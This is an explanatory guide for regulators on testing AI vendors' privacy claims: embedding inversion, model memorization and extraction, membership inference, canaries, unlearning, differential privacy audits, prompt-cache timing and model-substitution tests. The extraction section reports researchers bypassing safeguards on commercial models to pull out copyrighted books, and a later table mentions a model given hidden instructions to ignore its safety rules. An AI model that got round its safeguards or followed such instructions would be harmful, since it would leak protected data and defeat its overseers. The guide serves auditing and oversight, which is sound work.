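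Rounding each number to one of 256 values takes less computation than adding noise and barely affects search. In the tests by Seputis and Langerak, rounding cut the BLEU score from 59.1 to 19.0 on one dataset, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on another. However, those tests used attack models trained on unrounded embeddings. Noise also seemed to protect embeddings well until somebody trained an attack on noisy ones, so a vendor should not rely on rounding until somebody has tried training an attack on rounded embeddings.

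Tsai and colleagues' method finds which numbers in an embedding carry a chosen kind of information, such as names or symptoms, and adds most of the noise to those numbers. In their experiments, the embeddings leaked less and remained more useful than those from methods that spread noise evenly. The weakness is that someone has to decide in advance what is sensitive, so an overseer should test for kinds of information that were not chosen.

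Biometric systems can use stronger methods, known as template protection, because they only need to check whether two faces match. Under ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric data, nobody should be able to reconstruct the biometric from the stored record or connect a person's records across databases, and a company should be able to cancel a stolen record and issue a new one.

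A fuzzy extractor is one way to store a hash of a face embedding instead of the embedding itself. Websites do this with passwords, but hashing a face embedding directly does not work because two photographs of the same person give slightly different embeddings, and therefore unrelated hashes. A fuzzy extractor first corrects these small differences, often by moving each embedding to the nearest point on a grid, and then hashes the result. Most designs also store helper data that makes the correction possible, such as the offset between the embedding and its grid point.

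Prabhakar and colleagues found that this helper data reveals the face. Their attack produced a matching face in 61% to 99.8% of cases against three versions of an existing scheme. One version had looked safe because an older attack had succeeded on it only 0.8% of the time, but the new attack succeeded 66.5% of the time on the same version and photographs.

The researchers also used school algebra to break their own variant of a published scheme. Each time a person enrolled, the stored data revealed 120 equations about an embedding of 180 numbers. One enrollment gave too few equations to solve for the embedding, but two gave 240, which was enough to recover it exactly for all 1,000 faces they tried. A company that followed the standard's advice and issued a new record after a theft would have given the thief the second set of equations.

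The researchers' replacement stores only hashes of the grid points and the keys to those hashes. Every attack they tried on it did about as well as guessing, but the system became less accurate. The share of genuine users it accepted fell from between 77% and 95%, depending on the collection, to between 67% and 89%, and the share of strangers it accepted rose from around 1% to between 4% and 5%. Taking several pictures and using the majority result returned both figures to roughly their earlier levels.

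Even this scheme does not stop someone from linking a record to a person, because a login system has to recognize the same person again. Someone who steals the records and has a photograph of Anna can run the login check on each one. At a false match rate of 4%, the check would wrongly match about 270 strangers in one mall's records for one day, so the thief could not easily tell which record was hers. But they could test a suspicion that a particular record was hers. A vendor with protected face records can reasonably say that nobody has managed to reconstruct the faces, but should not call the records anonymous when they can still be linked to a person in this way.

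### A test protocol

Suppose the insurer's contractor does keep embeddings of accident descriptions and says it stores them "only in anonymous form". An overseer, or an expert working for one, could test that claim as follows.

1. Decide who the attacker is. A thief might have only the database. The company that hosts the database might also know which model made it. The contractor has the model, the claim numbers and perhaps the original messages. "Anonymous" without further qualification has to hold against all of them.
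2. Prepare the data. The expert looks at real records to learn their format, typical length and language, then writes several hundred invented accident reports to match. They go through the live system, so that they receive the same rounding and noise as real messages. Nobody's privacy is at stake, and the expert knows the right answers.
3. Choose the attacks. These should include a search for known sentences, an inversion attack trained for the right length and for whatever defense the contractor uses, and a classifier for injuries.
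4. Run two controls. First, the inversion attack should work on unprotected embeddings, or its failure on protected ones means nothing. Second, the expert gives the attack embeddings that belong to different reports. If it still produces "Nobody was hurt" and is right a tenth of the time, that tenth is guesswork.
5. Choose the measure. Exact matches are easy to count but miss the case where every word is wrong except the name. The expert should also count the names, dates and injuries that come back. For linking, the measure is the share of people found, together with the number of strangers who come up with them.
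6. Set the threshold before seeing the results. A success rate of 0.1% sounds small, but in a database the size of the malls' it would expose about 5,000 records.

The sampling arithmetic for deleted records applies here too. If the attack fails on all 299 test reports, the expert can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds on fewer than 1% of similar reports. This result does not cover later attacks, so the expert's report should name the attack and the date. When a better attack appears, the contractor should repeat the test, and the vendor should stop citing the old result.

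### What the law counts as anonymous

Under the GDPR, information is personal if it relates to someone who can be identified by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a test result alone does not settle whether stored embeddings are legally anonymous. An attack that takes one researcher a weekend probably meets that standard, but one that needs a secret key held by three companies in different countries might not.

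Whether data is anonymous also depends on who holds it. The leading case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymized form, without names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about the transfer.

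In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. It also held that pseudonymized data is not personal data in every case and for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify anybody. But the court found that whether the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to inform people depended on the SRB's own position when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte, which later received the comments, could identify them. The court set aside a lower court's judgment in the SRB's favor and sent the case back. It was applying the data protection law for EU bodies, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

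A vendor that receives only embeddings may use the second finding to argue that they are not personal data in its hands, because it cannot identify anyone. Sometimes it will be right. But while the SRB could withhold the list that connected comments to names, nobody can withhold Anna's face, and if the embedding model is public, a recipient may have all it needs to identify her. The third finding limits the argument further, because a deployer that photographs shoppers must still inform them even if it sends a contractor only embeddings.

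In November 2025, the European Commission tried to write the court's approach into the GDPR by proposing a new definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favored the change, the definition would have depended on what the particular holder could do. The Commission would also have gained the power to specify when pseudonymization takes data outside the GDPR. The National Law Review reported that in February 2026 Europe's data protection authorities expressed "marked unease" about the new definition.

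The member states rejected the proposed change. The position they agreed on October 21 keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymization, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the text may change. For now, an overseer should apply the current definition as the court has interpreted it.

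A dispute in Bavaria raises the question of how far mathematics can make a biometric anonymous. World, formerly Worldcoin, photographs people's irises to check that each person signs up only once. It converts each picture into an iris code, a string of numbers that serves the same purpose as a face embedding. In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority ordered World to give people a GDPR-compliant way to have their data deleted, and to erase some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis.

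World appealed, asking the court to clarify whether its technology met the EU's legal definition of anonymization. By then it had stopped keeping whole iris codes and was splitting each one into secret shares, held by different organizations. To split the digit 7, for example, a computer might pick 4 at random, then give 4 to one organization and 3 to the other. The two shares add up to 7 (if a sum passes 9, only its last digit counts). Either share alone could come from any original digit. The organizations can still jointly check whether a new iris matches an old one, without any of them seeing a whole code.

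Splitting the stored iris data into shares held by different organizations protects strongly against inversion by a thief who breaks into one of them. It does not prevent linking, because the system is designed to recognize anyone who comes back. A regulator would want to know who can submit an iris for comparison, what answer they receive, and what stops the organizations from combining their shares.

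## Testing what a trained model retains from its training data

A company can delete every stored text and embedding and still run a model that it trained on them. Models mostly learn patterns from their training data, but they also memorize some passages. Vendors often say that their models store no data, yet a vendor that has never looked for memorized passages does not know whether its model contains any.

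### When European law treats a model as anonymous

In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It found that information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned (trained further for a special purpose) on somebody's recordings to imitate their voice.

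Other models have to pass a two-part test. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the weights must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough. Regulators also consider attacks by people who were never supposed to have the model. They may accept less testing for a model that only a few employees can reach than for one that anyone can download.

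The vendor has to supply the evidence. The EDPB says a regulator may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty if it cannot confirm from the vendor's tests and documents that the vendor took effective measures, so the regulator does not have to extract anyone's data first.

### Warning signs first, then attacks

France's privacy regulator, CNIL, turned this test into a procedure in January 2026. The vendor first looks for warning signs. Those in the training data include names, faces or exact birth dates, rare records, and duplicates. Others concern the model, such as a large number of weights for the amount of data, or personal data in the fine-tuning set. A successful published attack on a similar model is also a warning sign.

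A single warning sign can be enough to require testing the model with attacks. In one of CNIL's examples, a company trains a model to recognize household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the data have a particular appliance, the model may be more confident about those homes, which would reveal that their data was used in training. Finding no warning signs does not prove that the model retains no personal data, and the vendor then has to look more closely.

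Testers start with the easiest attacks. CNIL describes a hospital that fine-tunes a language model, originally trained on public text, on pseudonymized medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are as easy to extract as the public text, or it can try harder attacks to find out whether they can be extracted. Stopping takes less work, but the hospital must then protect the model as if anyone could read the reports. Continuing makes sense here because a leaked medical report would do much more harm than a leaked web page.

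Testing a model that only classifies its inputs requires different attacks. To reconstruct a face from a face recognition model, an attacker can start with random gray pixels and have the model score how likely the image is to show a particular person. The attacker then changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the score, and repeats this until a blurry but recognizable face appears. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to test its software, explains this method and several others.

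PANAME is a free software library of attacks on AI models. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) explains that the project began because researchers had published many attacks, but mostly as experimental code that companies could not easily use. CNIL built the library with France's cybersecurity agency, a government unit that studies digital platforms, and researchers led by the institute Inria. They published the first version on December 7, 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026).

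PANAME, an open-source library, connects to a model, loads test data, runs attacks, calculates the risk and writes a report. It works with black-box or white-box access, and about 30 companies tried it before its release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. Its makers warn that a clean result cannot rule out a leak. Its main value to regulators may be that they can now run the same test as a vendor and compare results. Previously, a vendor could choose an obscure attack and report that it had failed.

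### Extracting a passage

Extraction is the most direct of these attacks. The tester gives the model the first half of a passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the second half word for word.

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities that it computes, so the same prompt can give different replies. A tester with the weights does not need to sample any replies. The tester feeds in the whole passage, reads off the probability of each token in the second half, and multiplies them:

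p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Fifty tokens are about 38 words. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of producing all fifty is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is about once in 200 tries. For text the model has never seen, this probability is normally far too small to matter, because ordinary sentences can continue in many ways.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens and measuring the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. The table shows the share of two novels that lay inside passages above three higher thresholds.

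| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
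| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers could regenerate nearly the whole book from its first few words. Yet they could extract only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained these books. A vendor could truthfully report that average and leave the impression that its model had memorized almost nothing, so it matters that the European test applies to every person.

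To check for false alarms, the researchers also ran their method on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage reached even a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold, apart from copyright notices and famous quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In one such book, it gave high probabilities only to widely copied text, such as verses from the King James Bible. An overseer should expect a vendor's extraction tests to include controls like these.

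A tester without access to a model's weights has to sample its replies. If a passage has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each reply, the tester needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failing to produce the passage in an afternoon of prompting is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't retained it.

### Recovering books from commercial services

Commercial services add safeguards that make their models less likely to reproduce training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, from four such services in August and September 2025. They gave each service a book's opening words and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of its text.

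To score the result, they matched the output to the book, joined matches separated by only a few words, and discarded any block of fewer than 100 matching words. The score is

words in the remaining blocks ÷ words in the whole book

The best run for each model recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked. The researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 still stopped after the first chapter. Most of their other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

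These results refute the claim that language models store no training data, and they show that a service's refusals are weak evidence about what its model's weights contain. The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the researchers used different settings for each service and reported the best run. All four models are also old.

Extraction tests on *Harry Potter* are less useful for estimating the risk that a customer's message can be extracted. Copies and quotations of the books are all over the web, so a model may have been trained on the same sentences hundreds of times, while a customer's accident report may appear only once. Most such reports probably can't be extracted. The exceptions are likely to be reports that staff copied into several files or that a company used repeatedly in fine-tuning.

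### How two courts answered the question

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contained copies of its training data. They reached opposite results, largely because they had different evidence.

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court in London ruled that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce any of Getty's works. Getty had argued that the model was unlawful because making it had involved copying its photographs, not that the finished model contained them. The judge therefore did not have to weigh evidence that training images could be extracted from the model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had produced such evidence in 2023, when they recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion by concentrating on the 350,000 most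 duplicated ones. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular training data and only reflected what they had learned from the whole set. GEMA showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics. The court compared these replies with the originals, ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, and concluded that the models had memorized them. It held that both the replies and the memorized lyrics in the models were infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

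The Munich court used the right kind of evidence, because if a model produces a long, distinctive text from a short prompt, the text must be in the weights, unless the system looked it up elsewhere. The London ruling is a poor precedent for a vendor that wants to call its model free of personal data, since nobody in that case tried to prove otherwise. Both cases concerned copyright, so neither decides whether a model contains personal data under the GDPR.

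The evidence also has to concern the work in dispute. In the first two American rulings on training language models, both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce their books. One plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, and Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of it at every threshold in the table.

### Membership inference and its false alarms

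Extraction misses texts that left only a faint trace in the weights. Membership inference tests for such a trace to estimate whether a given record was in the training data, without trying to recover the record. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training data was a psychiatric patient.

The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was among them. But some texts, such as formulaic accident reports, are easy to predict and can have a low loss even if the model has never seen them. Attackers therefore often train several models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. This is usually too expensive for a large language model.

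A test with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 documents that the vendor never trained on and 10 that it did. With a false positive rate of 1%, the test will flag about 10 of the 1,000. If it also detects 2 of the 10, only 2 of the roughly 12 flagged documents were used in training. A customer whose document is flagged would have about a 1 in 6 chance of being right to complain.

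Many published attacks on language models also looked better than they were. Researchers often used older web pages as the documents in the training data and newer ones as the documents outside it. A program could tell the two groups apart by looking for dates, without using the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr found that methods of this kind beat the best real attacks on all eight published test collections they tried. When Michael Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same source in 2024, most attacks did barely better than guessing.

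To know how often a test would wrongly indicate that a particular model had trained on a document, an outsider would need a copy of the model that had never trained on it. Zhang, Das and two colleagues therefore argued in 2024 that ordinary membership inference cannot prove that a model trained on someone's data. The EDPB cites their paper but also lists membership inference among the tests a vendor might run. These positions are compatible because a vendor, unlike a customer, can keep a random tenth of its documents out of training and measure the false positive rate on those.

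An overseer who receives a membership inference result, from either side, should first ask how the tester chose the comparison documents. If they differ in date, topic or source from the documents suspected of being in the training data, the result is very weak evidence.

### Planting canaries before training

Canaries avoid the comparison problem because the investigator creates the comparison documents. The investigator searched storage for the planted records in the deletion test, but here looks for their effect on the weights.

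Suppose the contractor that built the insurer's accident chatbot also trains a small language model to draft replies, and says that it never trains on customers' messages. The investigator could proceed like this:

1. Write one accident report with blanks, and fill the blanks at random to make 1,000 different versions.
2. Pick one version at random and send it to the chatbot as a customer. Keep the other 999 secret.
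3. Record a hash of the full list and the choice, so that nobody can later accuse the investigator of changing them.
4. Wait until the contractor has trained its next model, then measure the model's loss on all 1,000 versions.
5. Rank them from the lowest loss to the highest.

If the contractor told the truth, only the random draw distinguishes the planted version from the others. The planted version is then equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so the investigator knows, without needing a second model, that it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

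The figure is the chance of such a result if the contractor is honest, not the chance that the contractor is honest, which also depends on the other evidence. The investigator has to choose the model in advance, because testing 20 unrelated models and reporting the best result raises the chance of a false accusation to about 2%.

A single message may leave too faint a trace to rank first. To detect weaker effects, the investigator can write 100 pairs of reports and toss a coin to decide which report in each pair to send. If the model was not trained on the messages, the sent report should have the lower loss in about 50 pairs. A count of 65 or more would happen by chance less than 1 time in 500, so the pairs together can be strong evidence of training even though no single pair proves anything.

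The random blanks in each canary should include ordinary details, such as the weather, the street and the order of events, as well as names and policy numbers. If the contractor removes names and policy numbers before training, canaries that differ only in these will show no effect, even if the rest of every message went into the training set.

Most vendors do not let customers measure the loss on a chosen text. A regulator can require the contractor to run the measurement while the investigator watches, or to hand over the weights. An investigator who can see only the chatbot's replies has a much weaker test, because it works only if the chatbot repeats a canary.

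### What to conclude if the canaries have no effect

If the test detects no canaries, the contractor may not have trained on the messages, or it may have filtered out the canaries or trained on them without leaving a measurable trace. To tell these apart, the investigator needs a positive control, such as a second copy of the model that the contractor trains with another set of canaries deliberately included. If the test detects those canaries but not the ones the investigator sent through the chatbot, the contractor's claim looks much stronger. If it detects neither set, the test was too weak to show whether the contractor trained on the messages.

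A large vendor will not train a second frontier model for this purpose. But some vendors train on chats from consumers who allow it, so the investigator can plant control canaries in those consumer accounts and the main canaries in business accounts. The controls may fail if the vendor uses only a small share of the permitted chats, so the investigator might need hundreds of accounts.

A clean result also covers only the model the investigator tested. The contractor might have trained a safety classifier on the messages, or saved them for next year's model. To check the contractor's whole claim that it does not train on customer data, the investigator should also inspect the training sets and the programs that fill them. A scheduled job that copies chat logs into a training folder would be better evidence than any statistical test, and finding it might take less time.

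As with embeddings, an extraction test that finds no personal data rules out only the attacks the vendor tried, so CNIL recommends that vendors repeat their analysis as attack methods improve. If somebody later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the vendor may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. CNIL would not necessarily blame a vendor that had tested properly and reacted well, but in serious cases it can require the vendor to retrain or withdraw the model.

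### When a vendor says it has removed the data

A vendor that finds personal data in its model may promise to remove it. "Removed" can describe three different measures.

| Measure | What changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Output blocking | Some replies no longer reach users | Everything in the weights |
| Filtering before the next training run | The next model's training data | The data in the current model, and copies that the filter missed |
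| Unlearning | The current model's weights | Traces that ordinary prompts do not reveal |

The first two are common, and OpenAI uses both. Output blocking can help the person concerned a good deal, because most people only see a chatbot's replies. But the EDPB notes that it may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting the data. CNIL accepts that a sufficiently well-protected service could fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it does not. To show this, the vendor has to test the whole service by attacking it, and users must have no way of getting at the model. The vendor may then be able to claim fairly that users can no longer obtain the data, but it would still be false to say that the data had been removed from the model.

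Filtering works only if the vendor builds the next model without using the old one. Whatever was in the old model's weights may survive if the vendor trains those weights further or trains the new model on text the old one generated. An overseer should ask whether the vendor did either, and then run the extraction test on the new model.

Unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on particular data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which for a large model can take months and a lot of money. Cheaper methods adjust the finished weights. One reverses the usual training step, moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the unwanted text. Vendors have to keep these changes small, or the model gets worse at other tasks.

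Unlearning that changes a model's weights only slightly is often easy to undo. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, it retained 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. That rose to 83% when the researchers rounded each weight to one of a few values, which companies routinely do to save memory. The unlearning had changed many weights so little that rounding erased the change.

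An overseer should test an unlearned model as supplied, after its weights are rounded, and after some further training. The best comparison is a model that never trained on the removed text, if one is available. The two models should have a similar loss on that text. A much higher loss for the unlearned model is also suspicious, because it marks the text as something the vendor tried to erase.

### Why the final weights cannot prove removal

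Even a perfect match would not prove that the vendor had removed the data. Suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average age of the people in the data. Training on people aged 30, 40 and 50 gives a weight of 40, and so does training on only the 30- and 50-year-olds. Someone who sees only the final weight cannot tell whether the 40-year-old was in the training data.

Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a similar problem affects real models, which have billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights using small batches of records, and a batch without a particular record can produce almost the same adjustment as a batch with it. A vendor could therefore construct a plausible training history that left the record out, whether or not it had trained on that record. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is a property of the process that produced the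 weights, so an auditor has to examine that process.

An overseer can extract the data from the model to prove that removal failed. To support a claim that removal succeeded, the vendor should produce the list of training files, the code, the training logs and some intermediate versions of the model. The overseer can then pick two consecutive versions at random, repeat the training between them and compare the weights, allowing for small differences between machines. A cryptographic proof of the training data would make these records harder to fake.

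If a model's weights are identical with and without a person's data, the person has probably lost no privacy, since nobody could learn anything about them from the model. But the company may still have broken a promise not to use the data.

### Differential privacy

This idea, that a model should come out much the same with or without any one person, is the basis of differential privacy. It is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of possible models. Training is differentially private if

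P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probabilities. If ε were 0, no record could change them, and the model would learn nothing. The second number, δ (delta), allows a tiny chance of exceeding that limit.

Companies usually limit what a model retains about any single record by changing the training step. The program works out how each record would move the weights, shrinks any movement above a fixed size down to that size, adds the movements together and adds random noise. The size limit keeps any single record from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the movement it does cause.

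The guarantee also limits every membership inference attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Ignoring δ, an attack with a 1% false positive rate can detect at most this share of the records that were in the training data:

| ε | Largest share an attack can detect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Regulators can learn little from a vendor's claim to use differential privacy unless the vendor also gives ε, which sets the limit on privacy loss. When ε is 8 or more, the formula alone guarantees almost no privacy, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

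Because the limit is exact, an overseer can try to break it. Suppose a vendor claims an ε of 1. The overseer writes 1,000 canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether the vendor includes it in training. The overseer then runs a membership test, which detects 100 of the 500 included canaries and wrongly flags 5 of the other 500. The rates are 20% and 1%, and ignoring δ again, ε must be at least

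ln(0.20 / 0.01) ≈ 3.0

Chance could have affected both rates. Even at the unfavorable ends of their 95% ranges, about 17% and 2.3%, the result is still about 2, so the vendor's claim is almost certainly wrong. This calculation treats the canaries as independent, which is not quite right when they all go through the same training run. Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to account for this in 2023.

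In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited published code meant to train models with differential privacy, and showed with near certainty that it did not provide the claimed guarantee. Such errors can occur even when the mathematics is sound, because the program may add too little noise. An audit can only show that ε is at least some number, so if it finds no leak from the canaries, the overseer still has to read the code that shrinks the movements and adds the noise.

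The overseer also needs to know what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This is a strong guarantee for somebody who appears in one sequence, but the guaranteed ε for somebody who appears in 50 could be as high as 100, which is practically no protection. A vendor that trains on customers' chats should therefore calculate ε for each customer's whole history instead of for each message.

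## Testing a running service from outside

A regulator without access to a vendor's servers can still open customer accounts, send prompts and record the replies. Both the content of the replies and the time they take can contradict a vendor's statement.

### What a fast reply can reveal

A reply starts sooner when the prompt's opening text is already in the service's prompt cache. If unrelated customers share a cache, one of them can tell from this timing that another recently sent a particular text. A vendor that says it keeps customers' data separate would then be wrong, even if no employee ever reads a prompt.

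Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this with two accounts, one playing a victim and the other an attacker:

1. The victim sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else is likely to have sent. If one copy has no effect, the victim sends up to 25, in case the vendor has several servers with separate caches.
2. The attacker sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measures the time until the first token of the reply.
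3. The attacker also times a completely new random prompt.
4. They repeat this until they have 250 timings of each kind.

The null hypothesis is that the vendor does not cache prompts across these two accounts. Both kinds of prompt would then be equally new to the service, and their timings would follow the same distribution. To check this, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the moment when the two sets of replies are furthest apart:

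D = largest value, over all times t, of (share of matching prompts answered by t − share of new prompts answered by t)

If 80% of the matching prompts get a first token within 0.3 seconds but only 30% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.5. With 250 timings of each kind, the chance of so large a gap without caching is about

e^(−2 × 0.5² × 125) ≈ 7 × 10⁻²⁸

The researchers reported caching only if this chance was below 1 in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 0.27. They tested two prompts from the same user, then from two users in one organization, and finally from two unrelated customers, to see how widely each vendor shared its cache.

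In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 vendors. They found caching at eight, and at seven of those, unrelated customers shared a cache. One of the seven was OpenAI, where customers shared a cache for an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization. This result matched the companies' documentation, which suggests that the method works. For chat models, even the largest tests cost less than $9 each. The researchers told the vendors in October and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five vendors made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or updating their documentation.

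The privacy risk was that an attacker could check a guess about a long text. The researchers could not recover unknown prompts word by word, because they could not reliably detect one extra matching token and because each guess entered the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements. Standard forms with a few blanks might be easier to attack.

The timings also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, was a decoder, the design behind most chatbots. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The model responded faster when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one, yet it returned a different embedding for each ending. A decoder can reuse cached work for a matching beginning, but in an encoder the numbers for each token also depend on later tokens, so a new ending changes them all. This inference assumes that the model was a transformer, the usual kind of language model.

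A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek had a cache, and its replies included the number of tokens read from it, but the timings showed no difference. Timing also can't reveal a log that the service writes but does not use when it replies.

Regulators should test the route that customers use. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected to them directly. Accounts that went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, did share caches. OpenRouter used its own credentials by default, so all its customers looked like one organization to the vendors. The sharing was strong at Groq and Fireworks but slight at OpenAI, where 4.8% of the attacker's prompts hit the cache. It disappeared when customers supplied their own vendor credentials. If the insurer's contractor used such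 a gateway, a test of Anthropic's API alone would miss the problem.

### Is this the advertised model?

The result of an extraction test applies only to the model tested. A regulator may therefore want to know whether a service still runs that model, or ever ran it.

Testers cannot tell whether a service is running the model it claims to run by comparing single replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Small differences in hardware and software can change the wording. Testers therefore compare many replies from the service with many from a reference copy.

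Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic is

average matches between two reference replies + average matches between two service replies − 2 × average matches between one of each

If the first two averages are 20 and the third is 16, the result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 16) = 8. If the models are the same, the result should be close to zero. To find out whether a result of 8 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate the result each time.

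With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In summer 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. A vendor may have changed a setting or made a mistake, so a difference does not prove deception.

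A vendor might notice a customer who keeps repeating the same prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending the service 100 prompts from real conversations, once each. The researchers ran the genuine model 100 times on every prompt and ranked the service's reply among those 100 by how likely the genuine model was to produce its words. Every rank is equally likely if the service runs the same model, so if the ranks bunch together, it probably runs something else.

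The table compares this rank test with the earlier matching test. Each figure is the test's power averaged over every share of swapped replies, from none to all. Both tests allow false alarms 5% of the time, so a figure near 5% means the test is practically useless. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions are models compressed by rounding their weights.

| What the vendor serves instead | Rank test | Matching test |
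|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 63% |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% |
| 4-bit Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 21% |
| 8-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 16% |
| 8-bit Mistral 7B | 5% | 9% |
| 8-bit Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B with hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules | 89–90% | 77–80% |

Mild compression and occasional substitution therefore mostly escape detection. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's replies with those of an 8-bit version, the matching test detected the substitution hardly more often than it raised false alarms. Exam-style benchmarks did no better. On one, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a compressed version scored 77.8%. Asking a model its name is even less useful, because the vendor can instruct it to give a different one.

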